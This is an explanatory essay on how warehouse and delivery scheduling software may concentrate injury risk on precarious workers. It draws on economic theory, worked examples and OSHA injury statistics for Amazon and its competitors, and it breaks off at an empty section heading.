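# Algorithmic scheduling and injury risk among precarious workers

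## What scheduling systems decide and how injuries are counted

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate or pay workers, with or without a human manager's approval. It began on digital platforms and has spread to logistics, retail and healthcare, as Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, an editorial in an occupational health journal. Two of its functions most directly affect who gets hurt. Task allocation, which delivery platforms call dispatch, determines which worker gets which job, pallet, station or delivery. Shift scheduling determines who works when, for how long, with how much notice and how much rest between shifts.

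Many people who work under these systems are agency temps, seasonal hires, subcontracted drivers or self-employed couriers. The worry is that the software steers dangerous work toward those least able to refuse it. Most health research on algorithmic management is about stress. Bowdler and colleagues draw on a review of 39 studies from 2022 to 2024, which found time pressure, heavier workloads and lost autonomy. They also cite a survey of 27,250 workers across the European Union, in which each one-unit rise in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with a 21% rise in psychosocial risks and a 16.5% rise in health issues. These are correlations, and "health issues" is a much wider category than injuries. Working out who gets injured also requires knowing what the software decides and what injury statistics include.

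### How the software assigns work

In most warehouses, people still collect goods from the shelves by hand, a job known as picking. According to figures collected in *New Heuristics for Large-Scale Joint Order Selection, Allocation, Batching, and Picking* (2026), picking often accounts for more than half of a warehouse's operating cost, and pickers spend around half their time travelling between items. Reducing the distance they walk is therefore the obvious way to lower that cost.

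In warehouses, the warehouse management system divides up the work. Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 152 people inside nine companies in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom for *Humans in Digitalised Logistics*, found one in every warehouse they studied. The system uses the location, quantity and expiry date of each item, along with data on where the workers are and what they are doing. *Context-Aware Synthesis of Optimization Pipelines for Warehouse Optimization* (2026) breaks the calculation into steps. The software chooses which stored items will fill an order, groups orders into batches that one picker can collect in a single tour, works out the shortest route through the shelves, and then assigns each tour to a picker and sequences the tours. Orders can have due dates. The batching step limits each batch to the cart's capacity, which may differ from what the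 person pushing it can handle.

Pickers receive instructions through a headset or handheld scanner: go to this location, take this many, confirm. A Belgian warehouse manager told Zanoni and colleagues that safety suffered in a trial of scanners because workers looked at the screen while driving. Pickers can comply, slow down, or raise an objection with a supervisor, but the system records the time of every scan, so managers can see when someone slows down. One British worker said that managers ask questions after a gap of 15 or 20 minutes. At another British site, the system sent an automatic email after two weeks of underperformance. The manager had to forward the email, and it could lead to dismissal, though the researchers saw this at only one site. In its 2024 investigation of Amazon, the US Senate's health and labour committee (the HELP Committee) described similar controls: a time limit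 for each task, a limit on idle time, and discipline for slowness.

Some warehouses have replaced most of the walking with machines that bring goods to a fixed workstation. A British supermarket worker estimated that daily steps fell from roughly 20,000 to one or two thousand. The machine sets the pace, and workers repeat the same few movements all shift. The design alone is not enough to tell whether this makes the job safer overall.

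Delivery platform software offers orders to couriers, who may decline them. DoorDash, an American delivery company, describes a two-layer dispatch system on its engineering blog. Machine-learning models make estimates for each order, and an optimisation model then uses them to choose which courier receives which offer across the whole marketplace at once, aiming to offer each order to the courier who can deliver it most efficiently. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) describes how DoorDash can also adjust the share of deliveries that the system bundles into one trip and "peak pay", which is extra money for working at busy times in particular areas.

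Companies seldom publish their objective functions, but academic models give an idea of what goes into one. In *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026), a platform's revenue from a delivered order of value *v* is

(1 − *r*ₚ) × *v* if the order arrives on time, and (1 − *r*ₚ − *r*꜀) × *v* if it arrives late,

where *r*ₚ is the share that goes to the courier and *r*꜀ the share that the platform refunds to the customer for lateness. Suppose the order is worth $20, the courier's share is 20% and the refund 10%. The platform keeps $16 for punctual delivery and $14 for late delivery. So lateness has a price of $2, while a courier's fall has no price at all unless it delays the food. The model has a second goal, to minimise the average distance couriers travel. That should reduce exposure, meaning the amount of dangerous work a person does, such as kilograms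 lifted or kilometres ridden at night. But it is an average, and a low average is compatible with the same few couriers getting the long night rides.

Meituan, the largest Chinese food-delivery platform, released records of 654,343 offers to 4,955 couriers, who had the right to decline them, over eight days in October 2022. *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* (2025) analyses these records and finds that couriers accepted 89.1% of offers. Nearly a third of couriers (30.7%) never declined one, and the median courier declined four. The paper treats this as near-uniform behaviour, which seems a little hasty. If 89.1% is the share of all offers, couriers declined about 14 each on average, well above the median of four, so a minority must have made most of the refusals. The figures don't show why couriers accept or decline. A courier who never declines may be content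 with every offer, or may fear the consequences of declining.

Software for filling shifts plans further ahead. *(Un)healthy algorithms?* (Lind, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026), a study of Swedish logistics, lists predicting staffing levels and generating schedules among the ordinary uses of algorithmic management. In the larger companies that Zanoni and colleagues visited, a workforce planning system forecasts the labour needed for each shift and task, finds the gaps, and matches temporary workers to them through an online portal. It uses the forecast, the hours that contracts and working-time law allow, and the availability workers entered. Its objective is to keep headcount close to demand, almost in real time. One British site had more than 600 shift patterns.

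How workers can respond to scheduling depends heavily on their contract. Permanent staff generally get earlier access to the desirable shifts and can often volunteer for overtime. Temps enter their availability and are scheduled afterwards. "I first schedule permanent staff," a Belgian manager explained. Temps are also more likely to get late notice, irregular hours, nights and weekends. In Poland, workers on civil-law contracts, who fall outside the legal limits on employees' hours, described shifts of 12 hours and, in the past, up to 16. Temps can leave Saturday night unticked when they enter their availability, but few will want to look unwilling, because managers use performance data to decide which temps get more hours and which get a permanent job.

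### Full Facility Load Balancing

Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing works during a shift. Business Insider reported on it in June and July 2026, using internal documents and Slack messages. According to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time*, a summary of the June article by e-commerce newsletter editor Drecksler (2026), the tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes as package volumes change and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. The pilot covers Container Build, where workers load packages into outbound carts, and the plan was to reach all of Amazon's robotics-equipped fulfilment centres in North America within the year.

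The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, or about $28 for each hour saved. The hours are equivalent to roughly 3,500 full-time jobs. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not measured productivity. It also said that managers stay in charge and that the tool gives them information faster. Amazon had already presented a related tool, Project Eluna, in similar terms. Its article *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) described a system that managers could ask where to shift people to avoid a bottleneck, with a first pilot at a Tennessee site.

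Amazon warehouse managers overrode the staffing software, disabled it or found ways around it, according to Drecksler's July summary, *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), which also names a second system, DOPLERS. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, adds that managers used "loopholes" to add staff hours and asked their superiors to switch the staffing controls off. Managers complained that the software recommended cuts after a brief lull, or pulled people out of areas that urgently needed them. One manager, quoted by Drecksler (2026) in *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, asked whether the software understood that a man of six foot three and 250 pounds is better at "chasing", one of the jobs on the floor, than a 67-year-old woman who is under five feet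 tall and weighs less than 100 pounds. The manager's point was about output, but it also applies to injury, because a load that one of them lifts easily might hurt the other.

Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations alone would not change what managers did. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", one planning document read. Amazon replied that the story's premise was wrong. It said it was piloting the tools at a small number of US sites to inform managers' judgement, not replace it, and that the quotations came from an early-stage planning document.

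None of these reports contains any injury data, such as the number of workers hurt before or after the pilot. They also do not break down by contract which workers get moved. Moving between jobs might relieve a worker's back and wrists, but it might equally put people into unfamiliar work and remove the slack minutes in which they recover. Managers made the reported overrides. A worker who does not want to move has to persuade a manager, and hard enforcement would leave that manager less room to agree.

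### Precarious work and the power to refuse

A precarious worker is someone whose job is insecure. Power to refuse is a worker's ability to turn down a task or shift without a loss they can't bear. Job insecurity weakens this power because an employer can end an insecure job quietly, by not offering the next shift. A union representative at a British supermarket warehouse told Zanoni and colleagues that agency workers can lose their work if their complaints are pressed too hard, because "it's easy to say that you've got no work for them". Lind and colleagues use a model of workplace safety in which job insecurity and irregular income are economic pressures. Piece rates are a reward pressure, since they encourage people to put output ahead of safety.

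Still, precarious work and a lack of power to refuse overlap only partly. The flexible pool at the Belgian warehouses included students and pensioners, some of whom presumably have other income and can skip a bad shift, so they may have considerable power to refuse despite their precarious jobs. A permanent employee with a mortgage may have little, especially at the site where two slow weeks trigger an email. Migration status, savings, a partner's wage and whether there is another employer nearby also matter. Researchers often measure contract type because it is easier to find in a personnel file than these other factors. Studies of platforms tend to use dependence instead, meaning how far a worker relies on one platform or employer for income. Both are proxies for the power to refuse. A finding that temps have more injuries is not enough to show that their inability to refuse explains the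 difference.

Refusing also differs from contesting. Contestability is a worker's ability to learn of, challenge and reverse the system's decisions. A courier can easily decline an order but have no way to find out why the next ten offers were worse.

### Counting injuries

Counts of injuries mean little without the hours behind them. The standard US injury rate is

injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

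The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. A hypothetical warehouse with 30 recorded injuries over a million hours of work would have a rate of 30 × 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 6.0.

The number of injuries used to calculate a rate depends on the definition. Under the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, a recordable injury is a work-related one that leads to death, loss of consciousness, time off, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, or medical treatment beyond first aid. Certain serious diagnoses also count. A lost-time injury keeps the worker away for at least one day after the day it happened. European Union statistics count non-fatal accidents only when the absence exceeds three days. People often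 use "severe" for the injuries that OSHA requires employers to report, which are those that lead to in-patient hospitalization or the loss of a limb, finger or eye. Unions and researchers also use "serious" for every case involving lost time or restricted duties, which is a far larger group. These differences in definition alone can make two rates for the same warehouse differ several-fold.

Changes in hours worked, the rate's denominator, can also mislead. If software cuts the invented warehouse's hours by a tenth and the same 30 people get hurt, the rate rises from 6.0 to 6.7. Each remaining hour carries more risk, but the total harm is unchanged, so whether the warehouse has become more dangerous depends partly on which of these one cares about.

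Injuries to insecure workers are especially likely to go uncounted. A temp who hopes for a permanent contract has a reason to keep quiet about a sore shoulder. Temps without sick pay may work through an injury that would otherwise have meant time off, so it can go unrecorded. Strains that build up over months may surface after the assignment has ended. US rules require whichever firm supervises a temp day to day to log the temp's injuries, but reports can more easily get lost when a warehouse has several labour suppliers. One Polish company in the study by Zanoni and colleagues used 15 agencies. Self-employed couriers have no employer to keep a log for them, and even their hours are debatable because they depend on whether waiting for an order counts as work.

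Under-reporting of this kind can hide precisely the inequality in question. Suppose that agency temps work a fifth of the hours in the invented warehouse and suffer a third of the injuries, but that only half of their injuries reach the log:

| Group | Hours worked | Actual injuries | Actual rate | Logged injuries | Logged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 800,000 | 20 | 5.0 | 20 | 5.0 |
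| Agency temps | 200,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Whole site | 1,000,000 | 30 | 6.0 | 25 | 5.0 |

Temps can face twice the risk of other workers and still have the same recorded injury rate if their injuries are left out of the log more often. Equal recorded rates are therefore weak evidence of equal danger. Deaths and hospital admissions are harder to leave out, so comparisons based on them are less affected, but a single site usually has too few of them to compare.

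### Level, distribution and cause

People who say scheduling software endangers precarious workers may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A level effect is a change in how many people are hurt overall, while a distribution effect is a change in which workers are hurt, whatever happens to the total. Suppose the invented warehouse installs new software, and a year later, with the same hours, it has 24 injuries instead of 30, with 12 among permanent staff and 12 among temps. The site's rate has fallen from 6.0 to 4.8, but the temps' rate has risen from 10.0 to 12.0. A company that published only the site-wide rate would accurately report an improvement even though its least secure workers were being hurt more often. Software can also change the level without changing the distribution, for example by speeding everyone up and raising every group's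 injury rate by the same proportion.

The remaining claim, that the software causes the inequality, is the hardest of the three to establish. Zanoni and colleagues found that temporary and agency workers were more likely to get the heaviest, most monotonous and most closely monitored jobs. But they trace this partly to more or less informal rules that people in the warehouse had negotiated among themselves. At one British supermarket warehouse, management and the union had agreed to keep agency workers out of the loading and goods-in areas. The agency workers did most of the picking, and they were allowed to work in the freezer, at −31°C. A headset may direct them from shelf to shelf, but people had already decided who would work in each area, so new picking software would not change that division of labour.

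An audit, meaning a test of a system's records for whether some groups get more dangerous work or more injuries, could detect the pattern in such a warehouse but not its cause. Finding the cause requires a comparison in which the allocation rule changes while the workers, jobs and contracts stay the same. Even this comparison would miss a less direct effect described by Zanoni and colleagues. They argue that digital tools make it practical to run a warehouse on temps, by simplifying the jobs until a newcomer can do them and by automating the coordination of workers from several employers. If they are right, software contributes to the inequality by enlarging the group of people who get the worst jobs, and a fairer rule for assigning tasks would not undo that.

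## Why an allocation rule might send danger to workers who cannot refuse

Software can concentrate dangerous work on a few people even if nobody intends it and the software doesn't measure danger. The explanation starts from an older economic theory, which predicts instead that dangerous work goes to people who are willing to do it for extra pay.

### Compensating wage differentials

If two jobs are alike except that one injures more people, workers will choose the safer one until the other pays more. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential, and *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* traces the idea back at least to Adam Smith in 1776. In this theory, employers raise pay only because workers can refuse the more dangerous job.

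*Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025), a review of the economics of working conditions, sets out the standard version, which comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen. Each worker takes a dangerous job if the wage premium exceeds their own minimum for accepting the danger, and each firm keeps the danger if the premium costs less than removing it. The premium settles where the number of willing workers matches the number of dangerous jobs. If that is $2 an hour, a firm that could make its jobs safe for $1 an hour does so. A worker who would have accepted 50 cents still gets $2, because everyone in the dangerous job earns the same wage, and comes out $1.50 ahead.

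The evidence for this is mixed. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* quotes the economist Charles Brown, who in 1980 found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) describes persistent problems with the credibility of the estimates. Mas cites a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency in which small changes to the statistical model greatly changed the estimated price of risk and often made it negative.

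Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, made one of the more careful attempts to measure extra pay for dangerous work, using records of jobs across Brazil from 2003 to 2010. The figures here are rough conversions of their estimates as reported by Mas. With no adjustments, one extra death a year per 1,000 full-time workers went with wages about 16% lower. After adjusting for education, occupation, industry and other characteristics, it went with wages about 32% higher. Following the same workers from job to job cut this premium to about 4%, and also allowing for differences between employers raised it to about 19%.

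The drop to 4% matters most here. Lavetti and Schmutte suggest that it reflects a job ladder, with unsafe, unpleasant and badly paid jobs at the bottom. Workers who climb the ladder move to jobs that are both safer and better paid, which hides the premium for danger. So employers may well pay extra for danger, other things being equal, while the people in the most dangerous jobs are still among the worst paid.

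Workers can get stuck in worse jobs when other jobs are hard to find. Bonhomme and Jolivet (2009), in *The pervasive absence of compensating differentials*, fitted a model of job search to data from eight European countries. People strongly valued good working conditions, job security above all, but jobs that lacked them did not pay significantly more. In the simulations, worse conditions brought higher pay only when finding another job was extremely easy. An employer whose workers cannot easily leave has what economists call monopsony power, and can offer a worse job without losing all of them.

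An article in Regulation (2022), the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, replies that underpaid workers attract new firms, whose competing job offers will end that power unless the government blocks their entry. This argument is more persuasive for a logistics hub with a dozen warehouses than for a town with one. New firms also take time to open, and a temp who needs shifts next week cannot wait for them.

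Workers also have to know about a danger before they can demand more pay for it, even in a town with many employers. A driver for Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, may have ten or twenty seconds to answer an offer, according to *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics and company staff. If two offers look the same on the screen but one leads down an unlit road in the rain, drivers won't hold out for more money on that one. A warehouse picker who takes instructions through a headset may not learn how heavy a box is until lifting it.

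### Two workers and twenty dangerous jobs

In this invented example, scheduling software has 20 dangerous jobs to fill and offers each one first to worker A or worker B at random. A declines 80% of dangerous jobs and B declines 5%. Any job that one declines passes to the other.

Of the ten jobs offered to A first, A does two, and B accepts 95% of the other eight, or 7.6. Of the ten offered to B first, B does 9.5, and A accepts 20% of the remaining 0.5, or 0.1. The software could instead use past offers to estimate who tends to accept, and offer every job to B first.

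| Rule | Jobs A does | Jobs B does | Jobs left undone | Offers made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer at random | 2.1 | 17.1 | 0.8 | 28.5 |
| First offer always to B | 0.2 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

The two workers complete 19.2 jobs under either rule. If each job is equally risky for both of them, the total number of injuries stays the same but B's share rises. The company benefits because making 7.5 fewer offers shortens customers' waits. Nobody intended to harm B, and the rule does not measure danger.

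With these numbers, though, most of the inequality exists before the rule learns who accepts. When first offers are random, B does about eight times as many dangerous jobs as A, because B gets the jobs A refuses. Learning who accepts moves only 1.9 more jobs to B.

The software matters most when a few workers who seldom refuse jobs are in a pool with many who often do. Suppose there are nine people like A and one like B, and the software offers each of the 20 jobs to them in random order until someone accepts. B ends up with about 8.5 of the jobs, because several people may have a chance to take a job before it reaches B. If the software has learned to offer jobs to B first, B does 19 (assuming B has time for them all), which more than doubles B's exposure.

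Rules of this kind are common in dispatch research. In Ekbatani and colleagues' simulation, the baseline rule gives each possible match a score, here based on distance, and multiplies it by the driver's probability of accepting. A nearby driver with a score of 0.8 who accepts 30% of offers gets 0.24, which ranks below the 0.36 of a more distant driver with a score of 0.4 who accepts 90%. The aim is to save time, because while a driver considers an offer, the passenger waits and the driver is unavailable for other requests. A companion paper, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), covers systems that send one request to several drivers at once. In one of its examples, the best group leaves out a driver who accepts a quarter of offers in favour of a slightly lower-scoring driver who always accepts. The paper lists fatigue and traffic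 among the reasons drivers decline.

The idea dates back to at least 2016, when *Liftago On-Demand Transport Dataset and Market Formation Algorithm Based on Machine Learning* described an algorithm for a taxi marketplace. It ranks drivers by their predicted chance of accepting a job, then contacts the smallest group likely enough to include someone who will take it. The aim was to spare drivers irrelevant offers. If the threshold were 90%, the algorithm would contact only B, and A would never be offered the job.

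An allocation rule can learn more about workers' willingness to accept jobs on some platforms than on others. To match Lyft's data, Ekbatani and colleagues gave 10% of simulated drivers a base acceptance rate of 0.1 and 30% a rate of 0.9, a wider gap than the one between A and B. Meituan's couriers seldom declined jobs in the records used in *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery*, so there is less to learn about them.

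The risk to workers also depends on whether the software predicts acceptance in general or job by job. Lyft's simulation gives each driver a general acceptance rate, which it scales up or down with the quality of the ride. It therefore favours drivers who accept often, for good and bad rides alike. They work more and so face more total risk, but their injury rate per hour need not rise. The companion paper allows a separate prediction for every pairing of driver and ride.

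Suppose such a system learns that worker A accepts 95% of safe jobs but only 20% of dangerous ones, while worker B accepts 95% of both. With one job of each kind to fill, sending the safe job to A and the dangerous one to B gives 1.90 expected acceptances, compared with 1.15 if the jobs are swapped. B therefore gets the dangerous job and loses the safe one. A benefits from being selective, whereas a system using general acceptance rates would have sent A less work.

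### Penalties, pay and injury costs

The example doesn't show why B accepts 95% of the time. B may not mind the danger, but the way the company manages and pays people can also produce that rate.

An allocation rule can send dangerous jobs to workers who cannot refuse most directly by penalizing them for declining. Suppose a delivery pays $6 and a courier would want at least $8 to run the risk. The courier would normally decline, but if declining costs $3 in lost future work, accepting becomes the better choice, although the job is no safer and pays no more. The penalty is harder to bear for someone without another job, for whom losing $3 of work can mean a missed meal. A dispatch rule that multiplies a worker's score by their acceptance rate penalizes refusal implicitly, because it sends fewer offers to people who decline. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, a study based on interviews with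 16 Indian gig workers and 21 others involved in the sector, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) report penalties even for delays that workers could not control. They also found that many people had taken up gig work for lack of alternatives.

Pay per task has a similar effect, because a worker who declines earns nothing until the next acceptable offer. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom who volunteered their data. Uber pays these drivers for the trip and the journey to the pickup, but not for waiting. After it introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, drivers spent more of their time waiting, so they would lose more income each time they refused a trip. The study has no injury data, and volunteers may differ from other drivers. Pay per task also rewards speed, so it could raise injuries among all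 workers paid this way as well as shift them toward those who need the money most.

Personalised pay goes further by removing the premium itself. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's federation of trade unions, defines dynamic pay as variable and potentially personalised pay that an algorithm sets for each task. TUC (2026) notes that the price of a job can differ from person to person. Suppose a platform has two risky night deliveries. Worker A will not do one for less than $12, but worker B, whose rent is due, would do one for $7. If the platform posts a single price, it has to pay both workers $12, which is $5 more than B would have accepted. With personal offers, it can pay A $12 and B $7, but it pays least by giving B both deliveries at $7 each.

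In Rosen's model, a single wage protects workers who would have accepted less. With personal offers, the platform can pay those workers less, which gives it a reason to choose them for dangerous jobs. *The role of individual compensation and acceptance decisions in crowdsourced delivery* (2023) already provides the mathematics for such offers. It chooses each driver's task and pay together, using estimates of how pay affects the chance that the driver will accept. It is less clear whether platforms do this in practice. Binns and colleagues found that inequality between Uber drivers grew after dynamic pricing was introduced, but their results do not show that Uber pays people less because they have fewer options, and Uber does not disclose all the factors behind its prices.

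Contracts can also leave the cost of injuries with the worker. Suppose a job carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury that costs $20,000 in treatment and lost wages, an expected cost of $20. If the company bears this cost for its employees but not for contractors, a contractor is $20 cheaper for that job at the same pay. A manager or an optimisation model that compares only the company's own costs will send the contractor. The contract creates this incentive, so the same thing could happen without scheduling software. The company also has less reason to make the job safer when it doesn't bear the cost of injuries.

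### The case that software could spread the danger

There are also strong arguments that dispatch software could allocate dangerous work more fairly than the human supervisors it replaces, who have favourites and grudges. The informal rules that Zanoni and colleagues found in warehouses were hard on temps too. No supervisor can remember how many kilograms each of 200 pickers lifted last month, but a warehouse system that already logs every scan could work it out, given the weight of each item, and send the next heavy pallet to whoever has lifted least.

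Dispatch researchers already balance other things in this way. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) uses a language model to assign rides and instructs it to consider fairness between drivers as well as efficiency. The model receives each driver's completed orders and earnings, and could also receive their dangerous kilometres. *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work* (Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined courier-owned cooperative whose software lets a rider with a bad shoulder avoid heavy deliveries. The rider also joins a second cooperative without mentioning the shoulder, to earn more on good days, and no algorithm could balance the load on that shoulder across both.

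Leaving acceptance rates out of the calculation would not be enough to equalize offers. Ekbatani and colleagues also consider a rule that assumes the same acceptance rate for every driver, "for fairness or simplicity". In the two-worker example, this amounts to making first offers at random, and B still does 17.1 of the 20 jobs. To equalize offers, the software would have to stop passing A's refusals to B. A would then do 2.1 jobs and B 9.5, with 8.4 left undone. The company would have to pay more for those jobs, make them safer or give them up. Compensating differentials were supposed to force this choice, but it arises only once A's refusals no longer go to B.

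Injuries also cost companies money. An injured picker has to be replaced, an injured courier delivers late, and insurance premiums can rise. Mas thinks it plausible that US workplaces became safer over the past two decades because rising healthcare and compensation costs made injuries more expensive for employers. An executive at a large supermarket chain told Mas that injuries there fell quickly once the company decided the problem was big enough to assign its best people to it. A study of randomised safety inspections in California, which threatened violators with fines, found 9% fewer injuries afterwards.

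Because companies respond to cost, one that deployed scheduling software would have reason to use it to prevent injuries. But this is mainly a reason to reduce the total number of injuries, whichever workers suffer them. A company saves most by protecting the workers whose injuries it pays for, and they may not be the workers most at risk. Even for employees, the incentive is incomplete, because US workers' compensation premiums depend only partly on an employer's own injury record.

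B may also simply prefer the money. Some workers do sort into jobs by their attitude to risk. Mas cites a study in which single parents were more averse to dangerous occupations than other workers of the same sex. B might be young, have no dependants and be saving for a deposit. In that case, stopping B from taking night deliveries for the sake of fairness would cut B's income, even though B had not asked for that protection.

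B might also be the better rider. If B is half as likely as A to get hurt on any given job, offering every job to B first reduces expected injuries by about 9% compared with random first offers, at least until B gets tired. Software can also create a pay premium. The model in *A Framework for Multi-stage Bonus Allocation in meal delivery Platform* (2022) allocates bonuses where they most increase the chance that an order is accepted. A 2-yuan bonus raises that chance by 38 percentage points for an unpopular order that starts at about 45%, but by only one point for an order already above 95%, so the unpopular order gets the bonus.

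That model also shows the argument's limit, since the bonus depends on couriers refusing. If everyone on shift accepted as readily as B, the dangerous order would look like a popular one and carry no bonus. Sorting also seems to fail for the kind of work that scheduling software manages. According to Mas, the people who would give up the most pay to avoid irregular, employer-driven schedules are no less likely than others to have them.

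### Telling the accounts apart

Records of completed jobs cannot show which account is right, because B would have done 19 dangerous jobs and A almost none whether B wants the money, fears the penalty or rides better at night. A proper test needs a log of every offer, including declined ones, with the pay, what the worker could see before answering, and a danger rating fixed in advance. It also requires a measure of how badly each worker needs the income. *A Price Too High* (Laskaris, Hussein and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York couriers, uses dependence as that measure.

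With those records, the most informative experiment would make it easier to refuse a job, for instance by dropping the penalty for declining, and change nothing else. If B was accepting for lack of choice, B should turn down more of the dangerous jobs while accepting safe ones about as often as before. If B still accepts 95% of both, preference becomes the better explanation, although an overdue rent bill could have the same effect. Showing couriers the danger before they answer would test the information problem separately. They should then accept fewer of the dangerous offers, and the platform would probably have to pay more to fill them.

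To isolate the software's contribution, which neither experiment would do, a company could alternate between random and learned first offers and change nothing else. If the software were the cause, B's share in the group of ten would swing between 8.5 and 19 jobs. If B's share hardly moved, the cause would be something else, perhaps the refusals themselves or a human decision about who works where. Changing who pays for injuries while keeping the dispatch rule constant would isolate the contract's contribution.

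Such tests would detect a change in exposure long before a change in injuries. If one injury occurred per 1,000 dangerous jobs, the learned rule in the group of ten would cause B roughly one extra injury for every 1,900 dangerous jobs the company had to fill. By then, the company would have logged thousands of offers showing which workers were offered the dangerous jobs.

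## Injury logs and investigations in warehouses and parcel delivery

Companies do not release offer logs of that kind. The nearest public substitute is the injury log. US warehouses and delivery sites with 20 or more employees must send OSHA their injury counts and hours worked every year, and OSHA publishes the figures for each site. It has also required data on individual cases from 2023 onward, including the date, the time and the days of work lost. Unions, academics and senators have used these files mostly to study Amazon, which employed 39% of US warehouse workers in 2024.

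### Amazon against other warehouses

The most recent detailed comparison is *Failure to Deliver* (2025) by the Strategic Organizing Center, a group backed by three US unions. In 2024, Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.2 injuries per 100 full-time workers, and other US warehouses recorded 3.7. The gap was wider for serious injuries (here, any that led to lost time or restricted duties), at 5.9 against 3.0. The group wants Amazon's workers to unionise, so it has an interest in the result, but its figures come from Amazon's and its competitors' reports to OSHA.

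For lost-time injuries alone, Amazon's rate was lower than that of other warehouses, at about 1.0 per 100 workers compared with at least 1.3. Amazon's higher combined rate comes entirely from light-duty cases, in which an injured worker stays on the job with easier tasks. Amazon had 4.9 of these per 100 workers, while other warehouses had no more than 1.6.

An employer has some choice about whether an injury becomes a lost-time case or a light-duty case. A company with plenty of easy tasks can keep someone with a sprained wrist at work, while a smaller competitor would have to send the same person home. Across all of Amazon's warehouses and delivery stations, the lost-time rate fell from 2.6 to 1.2 between 2020 and 2024, but the light-duty rate rose from 3.3 to 4.5, so the combined rate fell only from about 5.9 to 5.7. Light-duty cases still lasted almost two months on average in 2024.

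An Amazon representative told The Nation (2024) that reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors report injuries under different codes. This is a good reason to distrust the split between lost-time and light-duty cases, but a weaker reason to distrust their total, which stays the same when a case moves from one category to the other.

Amazon has since reported that its recordable injury rate in US warehousing fell 16% in 2025 and 39% over six years. Its lost-time rate fell 79% over six years but was flat in 2025. If the 16% fall applies to the 2024 rate of 6.2, the 2025 rate was about 5.2. *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, an article by a workers' compensation lawyer (Gelman, 2026), cites a rate of 4.4 for warehousing as a whole from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which estimates national injury rates from a survey of employers. That average includes Amazon, so the rate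 at other warehouses was presumably lower.

Both sides also start from an atypical year that suits their case. Amazon starts from 2019, when its warehouses recorded 9.0 injuries per 100 workers, a rate 24% higher than two years earlier. The Strategic Organizing Center starts from 2020, the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025, and finds an improvement of only 10%. Injuries at Amazon had dropped sharply early in the pandemic, so starting from 2020 makes later improvement look smaller.

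### Choosing the comparison group

Amazon benchmarks its warehouses against the BLS average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees. The Senate HELP Committee preferred to use all warehouses, or all except Amazon's. In 2023, when Amazon's own rate was 6.54, the choice made a large difference:

| Comparison group in 2023 | Injuries per 100 full-time workers | Amazon's rate is higher by |
|---|---|---|
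| Warehouses with more than 1,000 employees | 5.4 | 21% |
| All US warehouses | 4.8 | 36% |
| All US warehouses except Amazon's | 3.7 | 77% |

Amazon defends its choice by saying that the warehouses it includes have 1,400 employees on average. The committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have more than 1,000. Both figures can be right because a few very large warehouses raise the average.

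Adjusting for size is reasonable if big warehouses do different work from small ones. But Amazon owned 168 of the country's 255 large warehouses and employed nearly 80% of the people in them, so its benchmark mostly compares Amazon with itself.

A better test would keep the large warehouses, leave out Amazon, and use only the OSHA files. Subtracting Amazon from the BLS average does not work because the BLS survey and the OSHA files evidently don't match well enough. If Amazon's large sites had its usual rate of 6.54, the other large warehouses would need a rate below 1 to bring the average down to 5.4, which is hard to believe.

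Amazon reports many of its buildings as courier sites, and in 2023 these had an injury rate of 6.3, below the industry average of 9.7. But that average includes firms that employ their own drivers, whereas Amazon's employees at delivery stations mostly prepare parcels indoors, and the drivers who deliver them work for other companies. In its 2021 data, Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category, although the Strategic Organizing Center could see no change in the work.

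The union-backed group's comparison of Amazon with other warehouses is much stronger evidence than its figures on sites that got worse. It stresses that 38% of Amazon's workers were at sites where the injury rate rose in 2024, and that the rate at those sites went up by a quarter. Injury counts at a single site vary from year to year, so some sites would get worse by chance even if the company was steadily improving overall. Selecting those sites afterwards guarantees an average increase, which can be large.

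Amazon differs from its competitors in work pace, machinery, goods, staff turnover and record-keeping as well as software, so comparing them does not show that software caused Amazon's higher injury rate.

### Robots and the pace of work

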